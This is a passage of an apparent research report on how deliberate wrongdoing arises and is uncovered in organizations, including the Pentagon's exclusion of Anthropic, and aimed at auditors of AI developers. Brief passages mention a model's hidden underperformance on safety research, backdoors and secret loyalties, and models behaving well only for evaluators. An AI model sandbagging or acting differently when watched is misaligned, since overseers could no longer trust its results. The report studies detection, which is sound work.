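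On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

### A supplier's influence over its own model

The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the appeals court's majority agreed, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The argument has some force because a developer decides through training which requests a model will refuse, and can change this in the next version. An army that has built Claude into its planning might discover only during an operation that the model will refuse a task. Eastman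 (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary that favors the government, summarizes the central point as a right not to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

Such interference could be covert, as GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research suggests. A military user would have more reason to worry about hidden underperformance than about a refusal.

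But this argument applies to every AI developer, including those that accept any lawful use, because all of them train their models and decide what the models refuse. A company that wanted to plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty could still sign the Pentagon's clause. Anthropic's restrictions, by contrast, were in a contract that the department could read. If the danger is a developer's influence over its model, the department would need to test every supplier's model and control when updates reach its systems. Excluding Anthropic addresses only a small part of the problem.

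The exclusion penalizes a refusal heavily, which could also make other companies less likely to refuse. A developer's refusal is one of the few obstacles to a government that wants a deliberately harmful function. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in court, saying the decision exposes American companies to punishment for rejecting Pentagon demands.

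### Two courts and two laws

The government issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on them. In August 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from their information systems.

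The appeals court held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. It did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or planned to. Both rulings can be legally correct because they concern different laws, but they give other developers conflicting signals about whether a government may punish a supplier for the conditions it sets.

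Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon declined to comment on the litigation.

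The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the exclusion stands until the court acts.

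### Which kinds of pressure leave a trace

Governments have several ways to get what they want from an AI developer, and an auditor can see some of them much more easily than others.

| Lever | How it works | What an auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The government puts a function or a condition into standards, tenders and contracts | Documents on both sides, some of them public, and test results for the function |
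| Legal compulsion | The government orders the company to act and can penalize it for refusing | An order in the legal department's files, which the company may not be allowed to show |
| Exclusion | The government bars the company from its business | A public decision if it carries out the threat, but perhaps nothing if the company gives in |
| Patriotic appeal | Officials persuade managers or staff that helping is a duty | Messages and people's memories, if anyone kept them |

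Purchases usually leave the best evidence because the buyer has to tell suppliers exactly what to deliver. IPVM reconstructed much of the Uyghur-detection market from tenders, product pages and software guides, without access to anyone inside the companies. A classified contract would be harder to find, but the developer would still need training data and tests for the requested function.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for auditors when the law compels a company to help the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. In the United States, the FBI can demand certain customer records and forbid the company to reveal the demand. An auditor who can't read such orders could still ask how many the company has received, who reviews them, and whether any led the company to change a model.

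Threats can work without leaving any official record. Amodei said the Pentagon had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense. The public knows about this threat because the company refused and its chief executive described it. A developer that quietly agreed would have had no reason to mention the threat, so the known cases probably overstate how often companies resist.

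Patriotic appeals are the hardest to detect, and they may involve nothing improper. Biopreparat's recruiters told young scientists that the enemy was already cheating, and an official could say something similar to an AI company's managers in private. The most likely trace is a change in the uses the company permits. An auditor can compare the dates of revisions to the terms of use with those of government meetings and contracts, and ask who proposed each change and what reason they gave at the time.

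## What the cases have in common, where they differ and how each came to light

In some of these cases a government ordered or paid for the harm, and in others a single intern or developer caused it. The table below compares the cases. It omits Meta's chatbot rules, because the public does not know what pressure led to them or how long they applied, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because it did not involve a harmful system. Several entries rest on disputed or incomplete evidence.

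| Case | Who decided | Who benefited | How many knew | Pressure | Missing check | Justification | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Supervisors in engine development | The company | At least six supervisors and an unknown number of engineers | Sales target; leaders who punished bad news | Objections went to supervisors who wanted the engine | Other carmakers did it | University road tests, then a regulator's questions | About nine years |
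| Grok's image editing | Managers at xAI and X; names unknown | The companies, if use grew | Unknown; safety staff reportedly gave warnings | Grok trailed ChatGPT | Few safety staff and no clear person to warn | Users are responsible for their requests | Anyone could see the images on X | Weeks at full scale, reportedly months before that |
| Grok's prompt edits | One employee each time, according to xAI | Musk, whose reputation or views they favored | Unknown | Unknown | No approval needed in February; someone got around review in May | In February, the employee thought it would help | Users noticed | Apparently brief |
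| ByteDance | An intern | Nobody, or the intern | One | Quarrel over computing | Nobody routinely checked shared machines | The victim deserved it | A colleague was tracing another failure | Ten days or five months, depending on the account |
| Davis Lu | A developer | Nobody | One | Loss of responsibilities | He kept broad access | Unknown | His kill switch locked users out | About a year |
| FTX | The founder | The founder and his hedge fund | Four main members, who learned in stages | Growth; in 2022, lenders' demands | Nobody inside could overrule the founder | Everyone would get their money back | Customers could not withdraw their money | Three and a half years |
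| Crypto AG | The CIA and BND | Their governments | The chief executive and a few others; some engineers guessed | Demand for intelligence | Hidden owners; flaws buried in the mathematics | Little evidence | Journalists obtained internal histories | Nearly 50 years until disclosure |
| Biopreparat | Soviet leaders | The Soviet state | Many of its scientists, in part or in full | Fear of American weapons | No foreign inspections before 1991 | The Americans were cheating too | Defectors | About 18 years |
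| Uyghur detection | Police forces and camera makers | The police and the firms that won contracts | Many people on both sides | Tenders that asked for it | The police were the customer | Makers don't control how customers use products | Researchers read documents on public websites | At least five years |

### Conditions that recur and conditions that do not

In several of the organizations, the people a check was supposed to restrain also controlled it. Volkswagen's engineers took their objections to a supervisor who wanted the engine, and two members of FTX's inner circle could have supplied both signatures on a customer account. The lone insiders exploited a simpler weakness, since nobody was watching the machines or prompts they could change. Checks were missing or failed in every case, but this is less informative because it is true of any harmful project that goes ahead.

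The justifications were also similar. Volkswagen's engineers said other carmakers did the same, and Biopreparat's recruiters said so of the Americans. Musk held users responsible for what they asked Grok to make, much as Hikvision left responsibility with its customers. Some of these arguments were persuasive because they were partly true. Other manufacturers had cheated on emissions tests, and users did type the requests.

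At Volkswagen, at Crypto AG and reportedly at X, people who worked closely with the product saw the problem long before the public did and told their managers. At FTX, by contrast, the engineers who best understood the exemption had written it.

Other conditions belong to one type of case. Only the lone insiders had a personal grievance, though one of them, the employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025, reportedly had none. Direction from outside the organization appears only in cases involving a state. Commercial pressure helps explain Volkswagen, Grok's image editing and the sale of Uyghur detection, but not Crypto AG, whose owners wanted intelligence more than profit. Close friendship held the group together only at FTX. Compartmentalization mattered at FTX, Crypto AG and Biopreparat, whereas the companies that built Uyghur alarms included the function in ordinary test lists and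 product pages.

These cases do not show that a secret comes out sooner when more people know it. Biopreparat employed far more people who knew part of the truth than FTX did, yet its secret lasted much longer. Whether those people could safely tell an outsider probably mattered more than how many of them there were.

Data on ordinary workplace fraud also suggest that involving more people does not necessarily expose a scheme sooner. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, investigated by the association's members, in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, whether one person, two people or a larger group committed it. Duration varied much more with rank. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by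 owners and executives 23. Senior people may choose kinds of fraud that are harder to spot, so their authority may not explain the whole gap.

### The "rogue employee" explanation

Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, testified under oath to a US House committee in October 2015, three weeks after US regulators publicly accused the company of using a defeat device. Horn said that, as far as he knew, no board had authorized the software and that "this was a couple of software engineers who put this in". When a congressman asked whether he really believed that senior managers had known nothing for years, Horn agreed that it was "very hard to believe".

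Horn had warned the committee that his answers were preliminary. Volkswagen's internal auditors had investigated for about ten days before the company handed the inquiry to a law firm. Horn also said he had learned of the device only around 3 September, so he may have believed what he told the committee. But the company could not yet have known that a couple of engineers had acted alone. Horn's remark about "the pressure and corporate profits", reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Volkswagen's US chief testifies he was unaware of emissions cheat*, suggests a cause that would have affected many more people.

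Companies have good reasons to blame a few employees early. The company can then dismiss them, customers can go on trusting its other products, and investigators have less reason to question senior managers. Blaming employees protects a company less in an American court. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen accepted responsibility for what its employees had done within the scope of their jobs and at least partly to benefit the company.

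Sometimes one employee is responsible for the harm. The evidence that Lu sabotaged his employer included his search history and code that identified him. ByteDance and Tian's former colleagues accuse only Tian. In both cases the employer was the victim and had good reason to stop the harm once it knew.

A few questions help distinguish a lone act from one that managers tolerated or ordered. Volkswagen's case is a good test of these questions because the company later admitted so much.

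| Question | What one would expect of a lone act | What Volkswagen admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained? | The employee or nobody | The company, at least in part |
| Whose work did it take? | One person's, using that person's access | Engineers at Volkswagen and Audi, and staff of an outside engineering firm |
| What did managers do when they learned of it? | They stopped it and kept the evidence | They approved it in 2006, 2007 and 2013, and in 2012 told engineers to destroy a document that explained it |
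| How did it survive changes to the product? | It disappeared, or the same person kept restoring it | Staff built it into successive engines and improved it |

The admitted facts contradict the claim that a couple of engineers were responsible. In May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's software existed only to beat the test and could not be used in the American project in that form. In October 2007, after a meeting that the plea agreement calls contentious, a supervisor let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass only with the device.

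In 2012, some customers' cars developed faults, and engineers suspected that the cheating software had been leaving the emissions controls fully on during ordinary driving. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. One of these supervisors approved an improved version of the software in April 2013, and a few months later was in charge of about 10,000 employees. In August 2015, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with California's regulator that continued to hide the software. The cheating had not begun with anyone disobeying management, but it came to light when an employee at the meeting disobeyed the supervisors and revealed that the cars behaved differently in tests.

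Even after these admissions, Horn could still be right that no board authorized the device, because the supervisors in the plea agreement all ranked below the parent company's management board. When the Braunschweig court convicted four managers in May 2025, prosecutors were still trying to find out how widely people at Volkswagen had known about the device, according to Euronews (2025).

An investigator needs to know when managers learned of a harmful function to tell whether they authorized it or tolerated it. They authorized it if they approved it before its release, even if an engineer had the idea, and tolerated it if they learned of it later and let it continue. Volkswagen's engineers took the idea for their defeat device from Audi, and their supervisors gave them permission to use it. The engineers therefore didn't act on their own, but on the admitted facts, the company's top executives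 didn't hand down the plan either.

Cases are hardest to judge when managers demand a result and avoid asking how staff achieve it. These managers may leave no incriminating messages. An investigator could still ask whether anyone had shown that the target could be met honestly, and whether managers questioned a result that their own specialists had called impossible.

Outsiders cannot yet answer these questions about the two edits to Grok's prompt, because xAI has not published its records of them. If the company's account is true, it has little to lose by letting an independent investigator read those records.

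### Who uncovers wrongdoing

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's sample. Internal audit came next with 15%, and management reviews found another 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. People who did not use a formal reporting channel most often told their direct supervisor. Telling a supervisor can work well when the employer is the victim, but at Volkswagen it meant reporting the problem to the people who were approving it.

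Frauds that managers commit, and that may benefit their company, come to light in more varied ways. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first prompted the exposure.

| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
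| Employees | 17% |
| The media | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC, the US securities regulator | 7% |

The list leaves out stock analysts and several smaller groups, who exposed the remaining cases. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%.

Employees' tips led to the detection of roughly a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's sample (55% of 43%), somewhat more than the 17% that Dyck and colleagues found. One likely reason is that employers usually want to hear that someone is stealing from them, but are less eager to hear that their own managers are deceiving investors. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Dyck and colleagues credited only the first person or organization to start the exposure, and a journalist they credited might have had a secret tip from an employee.

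Employees learn about wrongdoing through their normal work, but revealing it can damage their careers. Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of the alleged frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

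Auditors have a similar problem, because the company that pays them can replace them. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not. Yet auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Other things also changed in those years, but the rise suggests that auditors find more fraud when finding it is clearly their job.

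### How these cases compare with the research

No auditor exposed any of the nine cases in the first table. This is only weak evidence against auditors, because if they had a 10% chance of exposing each case, the chance that they would expose none of the nine would be about 39%. They also had little opportunity in some of the cases, since accountants are not normally hired to inspect a chatbot's prompt.

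A list of who made each case public understates the part insiders played. Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss police about the secret owners in 1977, but the police could not confirm the story, and it did not become public until 2020. Safety staff at X reportedly warned management about illegal images before users discovered what Grok would do. In both cases, the information did not reach anyone who could both verify it and act on it.

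The Volkswagen case came to light through tests the company did not control. Researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road, two of them Volkswagens. A congressman told the 2015 hearing that one car had emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level and another 5 to 20 times. He added that the university had spent a fraction of what the US Environmental Protection Agency spends.

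The road tests showed that something was wrong but not why. For more than a year, California's regulator asked increasingly specific questions and Volkswagen gave false technical explanations. An employee departed from the company's false account only after the regulator threatened to block the next year's models. The regulator would have had little reason to ask questions without the road tests, and Volkswagen could have kept making excuses if the regulator had not made that threat.

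The road tests worked because any normal drive revealed the cheating. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to test it through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer, and compare the results with the official evaluation. This could expose a model that behaves well only for evaluators. It would be much less effective against a backdoor, because a tester would have to guess the condition that activates it.

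### The cases that nobody has found

All of these cases are known because somebody failed to keep them secret, or never tried to. Projects that are still secret may look different, since their organizers may have been more careful than Lu or may have stopped before anyone noticed. Employers also keep some cases quiet. In ACFE's sample, victims referred only 54% of the frauds to law enforcement, and fear of bad publicity was one reason they didn't refer the rest.

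Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, found an indirect way to estimate them. The share of companies that commit fraud equals the share that commit it and get caught, divided by the probability that a company committing fraud gets caught:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught | fraud)

Only the numerator is normally public, so the researchers used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron, to estimate the denominator. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them unusually closely.

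Suppose this scrutiny revealed older frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny revealed them at 1% of other companies. If both groups had originally committed fraud at the same rate, ordinary scrutiny caught a third of the frauds, or less if the extra scrutiny also missed some.

With the real data, the best estimate was also about one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The researchers estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7% to 14%. They assumed that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, citing earlier studies that found no such difference. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest, the method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden. The cases were also alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, so they do not prove intent.

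The one-third detection estimate should not be applied to deliberately harmful AI systems. Large public companies have to publish accounts, and lawyers search for misstatements whenever a share price falls sharply. No comparable system exists for finding backdoors or secret loyalties, so their detection could be much rarer, though detection is nearly certain for a nudification site that advertises to the public. The estimate still shows that known cases can be a minority even in a closely watched field.

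Another problem is that this report includes only cases where something went wrong, so a condition they share could be just as common at organizations that did nothing harmful. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 50 build something deliberately harmful. Harsh targets are present at 80% of those 50 and 40% of the rest. An investigator who studied only the harmful companies would find harsh targets at 40 of them and might conclude that such targets were a strong warning sign. But 380 of the other 950 would have them too, so fewer than one in ten of the 420 companies with harsh targets would be harmful. To learn how much a condition raises the risk, researchers have to study companies that broke the law alongside companies that did not.

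## What studies of many firms show about which ones offend

Sutherland, who defined corporate crime broadly, was also the first to count offenses across many large companies. *White Collar Crime* (1949) followed 70 of the largest US manufacturing, mining and trading companies for an average of about 45 years. Courts and government commissions had made 980 decisions against them, an average of 14 per company, and 68 of the 70 were repeat offenders. Only about one decision in six came from a criminal court. Sutherland showed that offending was common, but could not show what set offenders apart because the sample included almost no law-abiding companies for comparison.

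*Corporate Crime* (1980), by Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager, examined 477 of the largest publicly owned US manufacturers and the actions 25 federal agencies took against them in 1975 and 1976. About 40% of the companies faced no action. The larger companies committed most of the violations, and the oil, car and drug industries stood out for their violations. But two years is a short period, and agencies may have watched those industries more closely than others.

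### How common offending is

*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, including Sutherland's, that covered at least five years of corporate offending. In 27 of them, researchers tracked the same companies throughout. The share of companies that offended at least once varies widely, as five of these samples show.

| Companies | Period | What counted as an offense | Share with at least one |
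|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of the largest US companies | 1890–1940 | Decisions by courts and commissions | At least 97% |
| 384 large US companies | 1980–1984 | Antitrust violations | 25% |
| 3,385 large US companies | 1996–2013 | Alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive conduct and pollution | 15% |
| 70 large Swedish companies | 1999–2008 | Court decisions of any kind | More than 85% |
| 567 Dutch chemical companies | 2007–2021 | Violations that inspectors recorded | 94% |

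The table gives little evidence about whether Dutch chemical companies are less honest than American ones, because Dutch inspectors visited most sites at least every three years and recorded small faults, while the study of 3,385 companies counted only cases that an enforcement agency had brought. A base rate is therefore meaningful only with a description of what the researchers counted and how hard anyone looked. All five figures also leave out undetected offenses, and Dyck and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of securities fraud goes undetected.

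Most of the studies in the review cover large, listed US companies and only one or two types of offense. Kluin and colleagues could not obtain most of the original data, so they describe the findings without calculating an average effect.

### A small group with long records

The Dutch figures come from Kluin, Blokland and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations*. They used records of 5,975 inspections under the Seveso Directive, a European law on sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Nearly every company had broken a rule, but 11% of them committed 34% of the violations. These companies received less than a fifth of the inspections, so extra attention from inspectors cannot fully explain their records.

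*Pinpointing persistent polluters* (Hunter, 2023) found a similar group among 2,952 companies with environmental offenses in England, where 528 companies had committed half of the violations. In the sample of 3,385 US companies, about 3% belonged to a group that offended often.

A company with a long record of violations may be improving. More than three quarters of the Dutch companies with over 40 violations belonged to groups whose yearly numbers were falling. Meanwhile, a group of 36 companies went from the second-lowest level of violations in 2007 to the highest by 2021. An inspector who ranked companies by total violations would have noticed these 36 late.

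The main weakness of the Dutch study is that it did not measure how serious the violations were. An employee drinking coffee in a room with dangerous substances counted the same as neglect that led to a devastating fire. The records also did not show whether anyone broke a rule on purpose, and deliberate harm may follow a different pattern from sloppiness.

Simpson and van Rooij summarize other work on the same Dutch sites, which found little sign that companies specialize in one kind of violation. A company that keeps breaking one rule may simply lack the expertise to follow it, whereas one that breaks many unrelated rules more probably has a problem with its management or culture. But all of these rules concerned safety, working conditions or the environment, so the finding does not show that a company with unsafe storage tanks is also likely to deceive its customers.

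### Size, industry and age

Size is the most commonly reported difference between offenders and other companies. About a dozen of the studies in Kluin and colleagues' review found more offending among larger companies, but part of this may come from counting total violations instead of violations per facility. A company with 50 factories and 25 violations has a longer record than one with two factories and two violations, but half as many violations per factory. One study of US paper, oil and steel companies found that those with more facilities had more violations in total but a lower rate.

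Researchers agree that some industries offend more than others but disagree about which ones. Clinard and Yeager singled out the oil, car and drug industries, while later studies pointed to manufacturing in Sweden and finance in Australia. In the Dutch chemical sector, a company's line of business was almost no help in predicting whether its violations would rise or fall.

The evidence on age is even less settled. One US study found that older companies had more years with violations, but they had also existed for longer. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the companies, the younger ones had the higher risk. Two other studies found no effect of age on financial wrongdoing once they accounted for how complicated a company's structure was. In England, Hunter found that companies that were newer at their first environmental offense were more likely to offend again.

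### Companies in financial trouble

If the financial pressure seen in several of the cases is a general cause of offending, companies in financial trouble should offend more than healthy ones.

*Testing the assumptions of history-dependent approaches to regulation* (Hunter, 2025) compared three groups of companies in England and Wales: 4,500 with no record of environmental violations, 445 with one violation and 1,826 with several. The violations dated from 2010 to 2021. Companies with more debt due within a year, fewer assets, lower net income and a lower return on capital were more likely to be violators. Utilities were especially likely to be repeat violators.

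Violators also tended to have a higher return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' money), which seems to point the other way, but borrowing could explain this. Suppose two companies each use £100 million of capital. The first has no loans and earns £10 million, so its return on both capital and equity is 10%. The second earns only £8 million and is riskier because it has £80 million in loans at 5% interest. Its return on capital is 8%, but after £4 million in interest, its owners make £4 million on their £20 million, a return on equity of 20%.

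Hunter concludes that financial difficulty may help regulators identify companies at risk, including some that have not yet offended. This would help because regulators often concentrate on companies with a record, and even a first offense can do great damage. But some companies without a record may have offended without being caught. The study also cannot establish that financial difficulty causes violations, since poor management might cause both.

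Several older studies in the review link weak profits or a weak economy to more offending, especially against antitrust law. Sally Simpson's 1986 study of 52 US manufacturers over 55 years found that as a measure of industry profitability rose, serious antitrust violations fell but trivial ones increased. So whether hard times seem to cause crime may depend partly on which crimes a researcher counts.

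### Companies that are doing well

Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, found nearly the opposite. In a sample of 194 large US manufacturers, companies were more likely to act illegally when they performed better than they had aimed to or better than outsiders expected. The effect of exceeding outsiders' expectations was stronger at prominent companies.

Researchers suggest two reasons why success may lead managers to break the law. Success raises expectations, so managers who have just had an excellent year may offend because they fear disappointing people the next year. This reflects loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Success can also make managers overconfident about their judgment and their chances of escaping punishment. Research by Uymaz fits this second reason. According to the University of East Anglia,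 it linked overconfident finance chiefs to higher penalties for environmental violations.

Kluin and colleagues' review lists Mishina's study among the evidence that poor performance increases offending. That is defensible if poor performance includes poor results that managers fear in the future, but it hides the study's main finding, which is about companies that were doing well at the time. A weakness of the study is that journalists and regulators watch prominent companies more closely, so these companies may get caught more often without offending more.

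The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if pressure depends on the gap between what people expect of a company and what it can honestly deliver. A failing company faces this pressure because it can't meet even modest goals. A successful one can face it too, if investors who have seen sales triple want them to triple again. Falling just short of a goal can be enough to create this pressure, as it was in the goal-setting experiment and at FTX, which was growing very fast when Singh backdated transfers. Overconfidence doesn't fit this account, because an overconfident manager may feel no pressure.

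Nobody has settled the dispute, partly because researchers measure performance differently and study different offenses. A third possibility is that the strongest and weakest performers are both more likely to offend than companies in the middle. In that case, a study that looked only for a straight-line relationship could find a positive effect, a negative one or none, depending on which companies were in its sample. For now, profits alone are a poor way to tell which companies will offend.

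### Checks and culture

Large studies have barely tested whether missing or captured checks, which were common in the cases, make offending more likely. Of the studies in the review that tracked the same companies over time, only about a fifth looked at corporate governance, and those measured things that are easy to count.

One study found that having more outsiders on the board made no difference to antitrust offenses among 384 large US companies. Other studies found more offenses at companies with larger boards, and fewer after a change of chief executive. The number of outside directors doesn't show whether they could overrule the person in charge, so the first finding is not evidence that independent oversight is useless.

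There is somewhat more evidence on culture. In their Dutch study, Kluin and colleagues summarize a 2021 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, by Natasha Pusch and Kristy Holtfreter. Company size predicted corporate crime however the data were analyzed. An ethical culture was associated with less crime in simple comparisons. Financial strain predicted crime only in analyses that accounted for other factors. The finding on culture supports van Rooij and Fine's view that culture matters, but less firmly than their three vivid cases might suggest.

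Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined more than 30 years of research on individual decisions in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010). The title refers to three possible sources of unethical choices at work, and they found support for all of them:

| Source | More unethical choices | Fewer unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Willingness to manipulate others; a belief that right and wrong depend on the situation | More developed moral reasoning; satisfaction with the job |
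| The situation | Harm that seems small, distant or unlikely | Harm that is serious and close; agreement among colleagues that the act is wrong |
| The organization | A climate in which people look after themselves | A climate of concern for others; a code of conduct that managers enforce |

Merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference once other organizational factors were taken into account. The situation's influence is relevant to compartmentalization, because an engineer who sees only one component may find the eventual harm distant and unlikely. Many of the underlying studies, though, relied on questionnaires and covered everyday misconduct such as lying to a colleague or padding expenses. Organized corporate crime takes longer and involves more people, so the same factors may not have the same weight.

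### Sanctions and morality

In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson tested how business people weigh punishment against conscience. They gave respondents, mostly business students, short stories about a manager who commits a corporate offense (price-fixing, bribery, falsifying sales figures or breaking pollution limits). They varied details of the company and the manager's situation from story to story, and asked respondents how likely they were to do what the manager did.

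Respondents who thought an act was very wrong said they would not do it, and the risk of punishment hardly affected their answers. The threat of punishment did make respondents with weaker moral objections less willing to offend.

If real managers are similar, neutralization removes a person's moral objection and leaves only the fear of getting caught, which is weak where detection is rare. The experiment is limited because respondents risked nothing and may have wanted to look respectable. The researchers also could randomly assign the details of a story but not people's moral beliefs, so people with strong beliefs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

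### Do penalties and inspections work?

*What Works?* (2016), by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, combined 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It compared new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations deterred both companies and individuals more consistently. The same four researchers had worked on an earlier review, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), which also searched for unpublished studies because journals may be less interested in policies that had no effect.

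Punishment may still deter companies. Authorities seldom impose severe penalties on them, so researchers have few cases to study. The studies also measure different things. A large fine may deter the company that pays it, its competitors, both or neither. Heavy-handed enforcement can provoke defiance if managers think it unfair.

A company's history can be misleading here as well. The review describes a study of workplace-safety violations at 55 US paper, oil and steel companies. Companies with more past violations went on to have more than other companies did, but individual companies had fewer in later years. Both can be true if, for example, one company goes from ten violations to seven and another from two to one. The first is still the worse offender, but both have improved. Someone who only compared companies would conclude that enforcement had failed.

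The evidence on whether sanctions reduce reoffending is mixed. Some studies found less reoffending after criminal penalties, while Hunter's 2023 study of English polluters found that sanctions made little difference.

### Compliance programs that protect the company

US sentencing guidelines provide for more lenient treatment of companies with an effective compliance program, a set of internal rules, training and checks meant to prevent lawbreaking. Huang (2026) found modest benefits in convictions and probation, but no consistent benefit in fines. According to Simpson and van Rooij, companies with programs paid higher fines than others under President Obama, about the same under President Trump and lower fines under President Biden. Having a program did not help publicly traded companies more than others.

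Huang uses the term "defensive compliance" for a program that a company adopts to reduce its liability, by analogy with doctors who order procedures mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Such a program could still prevent some harm, but the company has little reason to find out whether it works, and uncovering wrongdoing creates evidence that could be used against the company.

Huang's data cover only organizations that a court sentenced, so they cannot show how much compliance programs reduce crime. They would also miss companies whose programs persuaded prosecutors not to bring charges, which might be the largest benefit. The inconsistent fines suggest that a company can't count on leniency, but an auditor can't use them to judge whether a company's program is sincere.

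### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Few companies build the most capable AI models, so any statistical comparison of them is weak. Suppose that researchers study 20 developers, half of them with harsh targets, and that such targets double the risk of a deliberate offense from 20% to 40%. The researchers would still have about a 22% chance of finding no more offenders among the ten developers with harsh targets than among the other ten. They could easily miss even a strong cause, and they could also mistake a coincidence for one.

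Many AI developers also have short histories. xAI was less than three years old when Grok's image editing caused a scandal, too young to provide the five years of data that the review required. Young companies may behave differently for reasons besides inexperience. Wu, van Rooij and Kluin argue in *Organizational life‑cycle analysis of corporate offending* that a company's contacts with regulators change as it matures, and that these contacts shape its view of what regulators expect and how far it can fall short. A developer that grew large before any inspector visited may have learned that regulators were not checking its conduct.

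Unsettled law causes a more basic problem because nearly all of these studies identify offenders from official records. Without a regulator's finding over Grok's images, a researcher using the same method would have to count X and xAI as compliant. The numbers also depend heavily on enforcement, and an industry without inspections would have no violations on record. In the Dutch records, inspectors found 226 violations in 105 inspections in 2007 and 1,153 in 441 inspections in 2013.

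The offenses also differ, because price-fixing and pollution have long been illegal and inspectors know how to look for them, while a backdoor in a model may break no specific rule and leave nothing for an inspector to measure. Most of the studies also count violations without recording whether anyone intended them. They concern what companies do as organizations, so we can learn almost nothing from them about a lone insider such as Davis Lu. We can learn almost nothing about state-directed projects either, because even Karstedt and colleagues' study of atrocity crimes has no comparison group.

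Some findings still seem likely to apply to AI developers. Violations were concentrated in a minority of companies in several countries and under quite different laws, so AI developers are probably no exception. The finding that a code of conduct does little unless managers enforce it probably applies too, because it concerns how people behave at work rather than any particular technology. The lists of dangerous industries and the effect of company size are much less useful, since researchers disagree about the industries and nearly all the leading AI developers are large.

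The dispute over pressure matters most for AI, because a developer can be losing huge sums while investors expect extraordinary growth. Such a company is in financial difficulty by Hunter's measures and faces high expectations by Mishina's, but neither study included such companies as a separate group. A better comparison would be with other young technology companies that grew quickly on investors' money, some of which deceived people and many of which did not. That comparison remains to be made, because existing research mostly covers large, established companies.

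## Warning indicators for auditors of AI developers

Warning indicators can help an auditor decide where to look in an AI developer, even though researchers have not yet compared such companies with similar ones. These indicators are observable facts, such as an unanswered safety warning, that make deliberate wrongdoing more likely but do not prove it. Accountants, bank supervisors and researchers already use similar indicators in other industries.

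### Three existing methods

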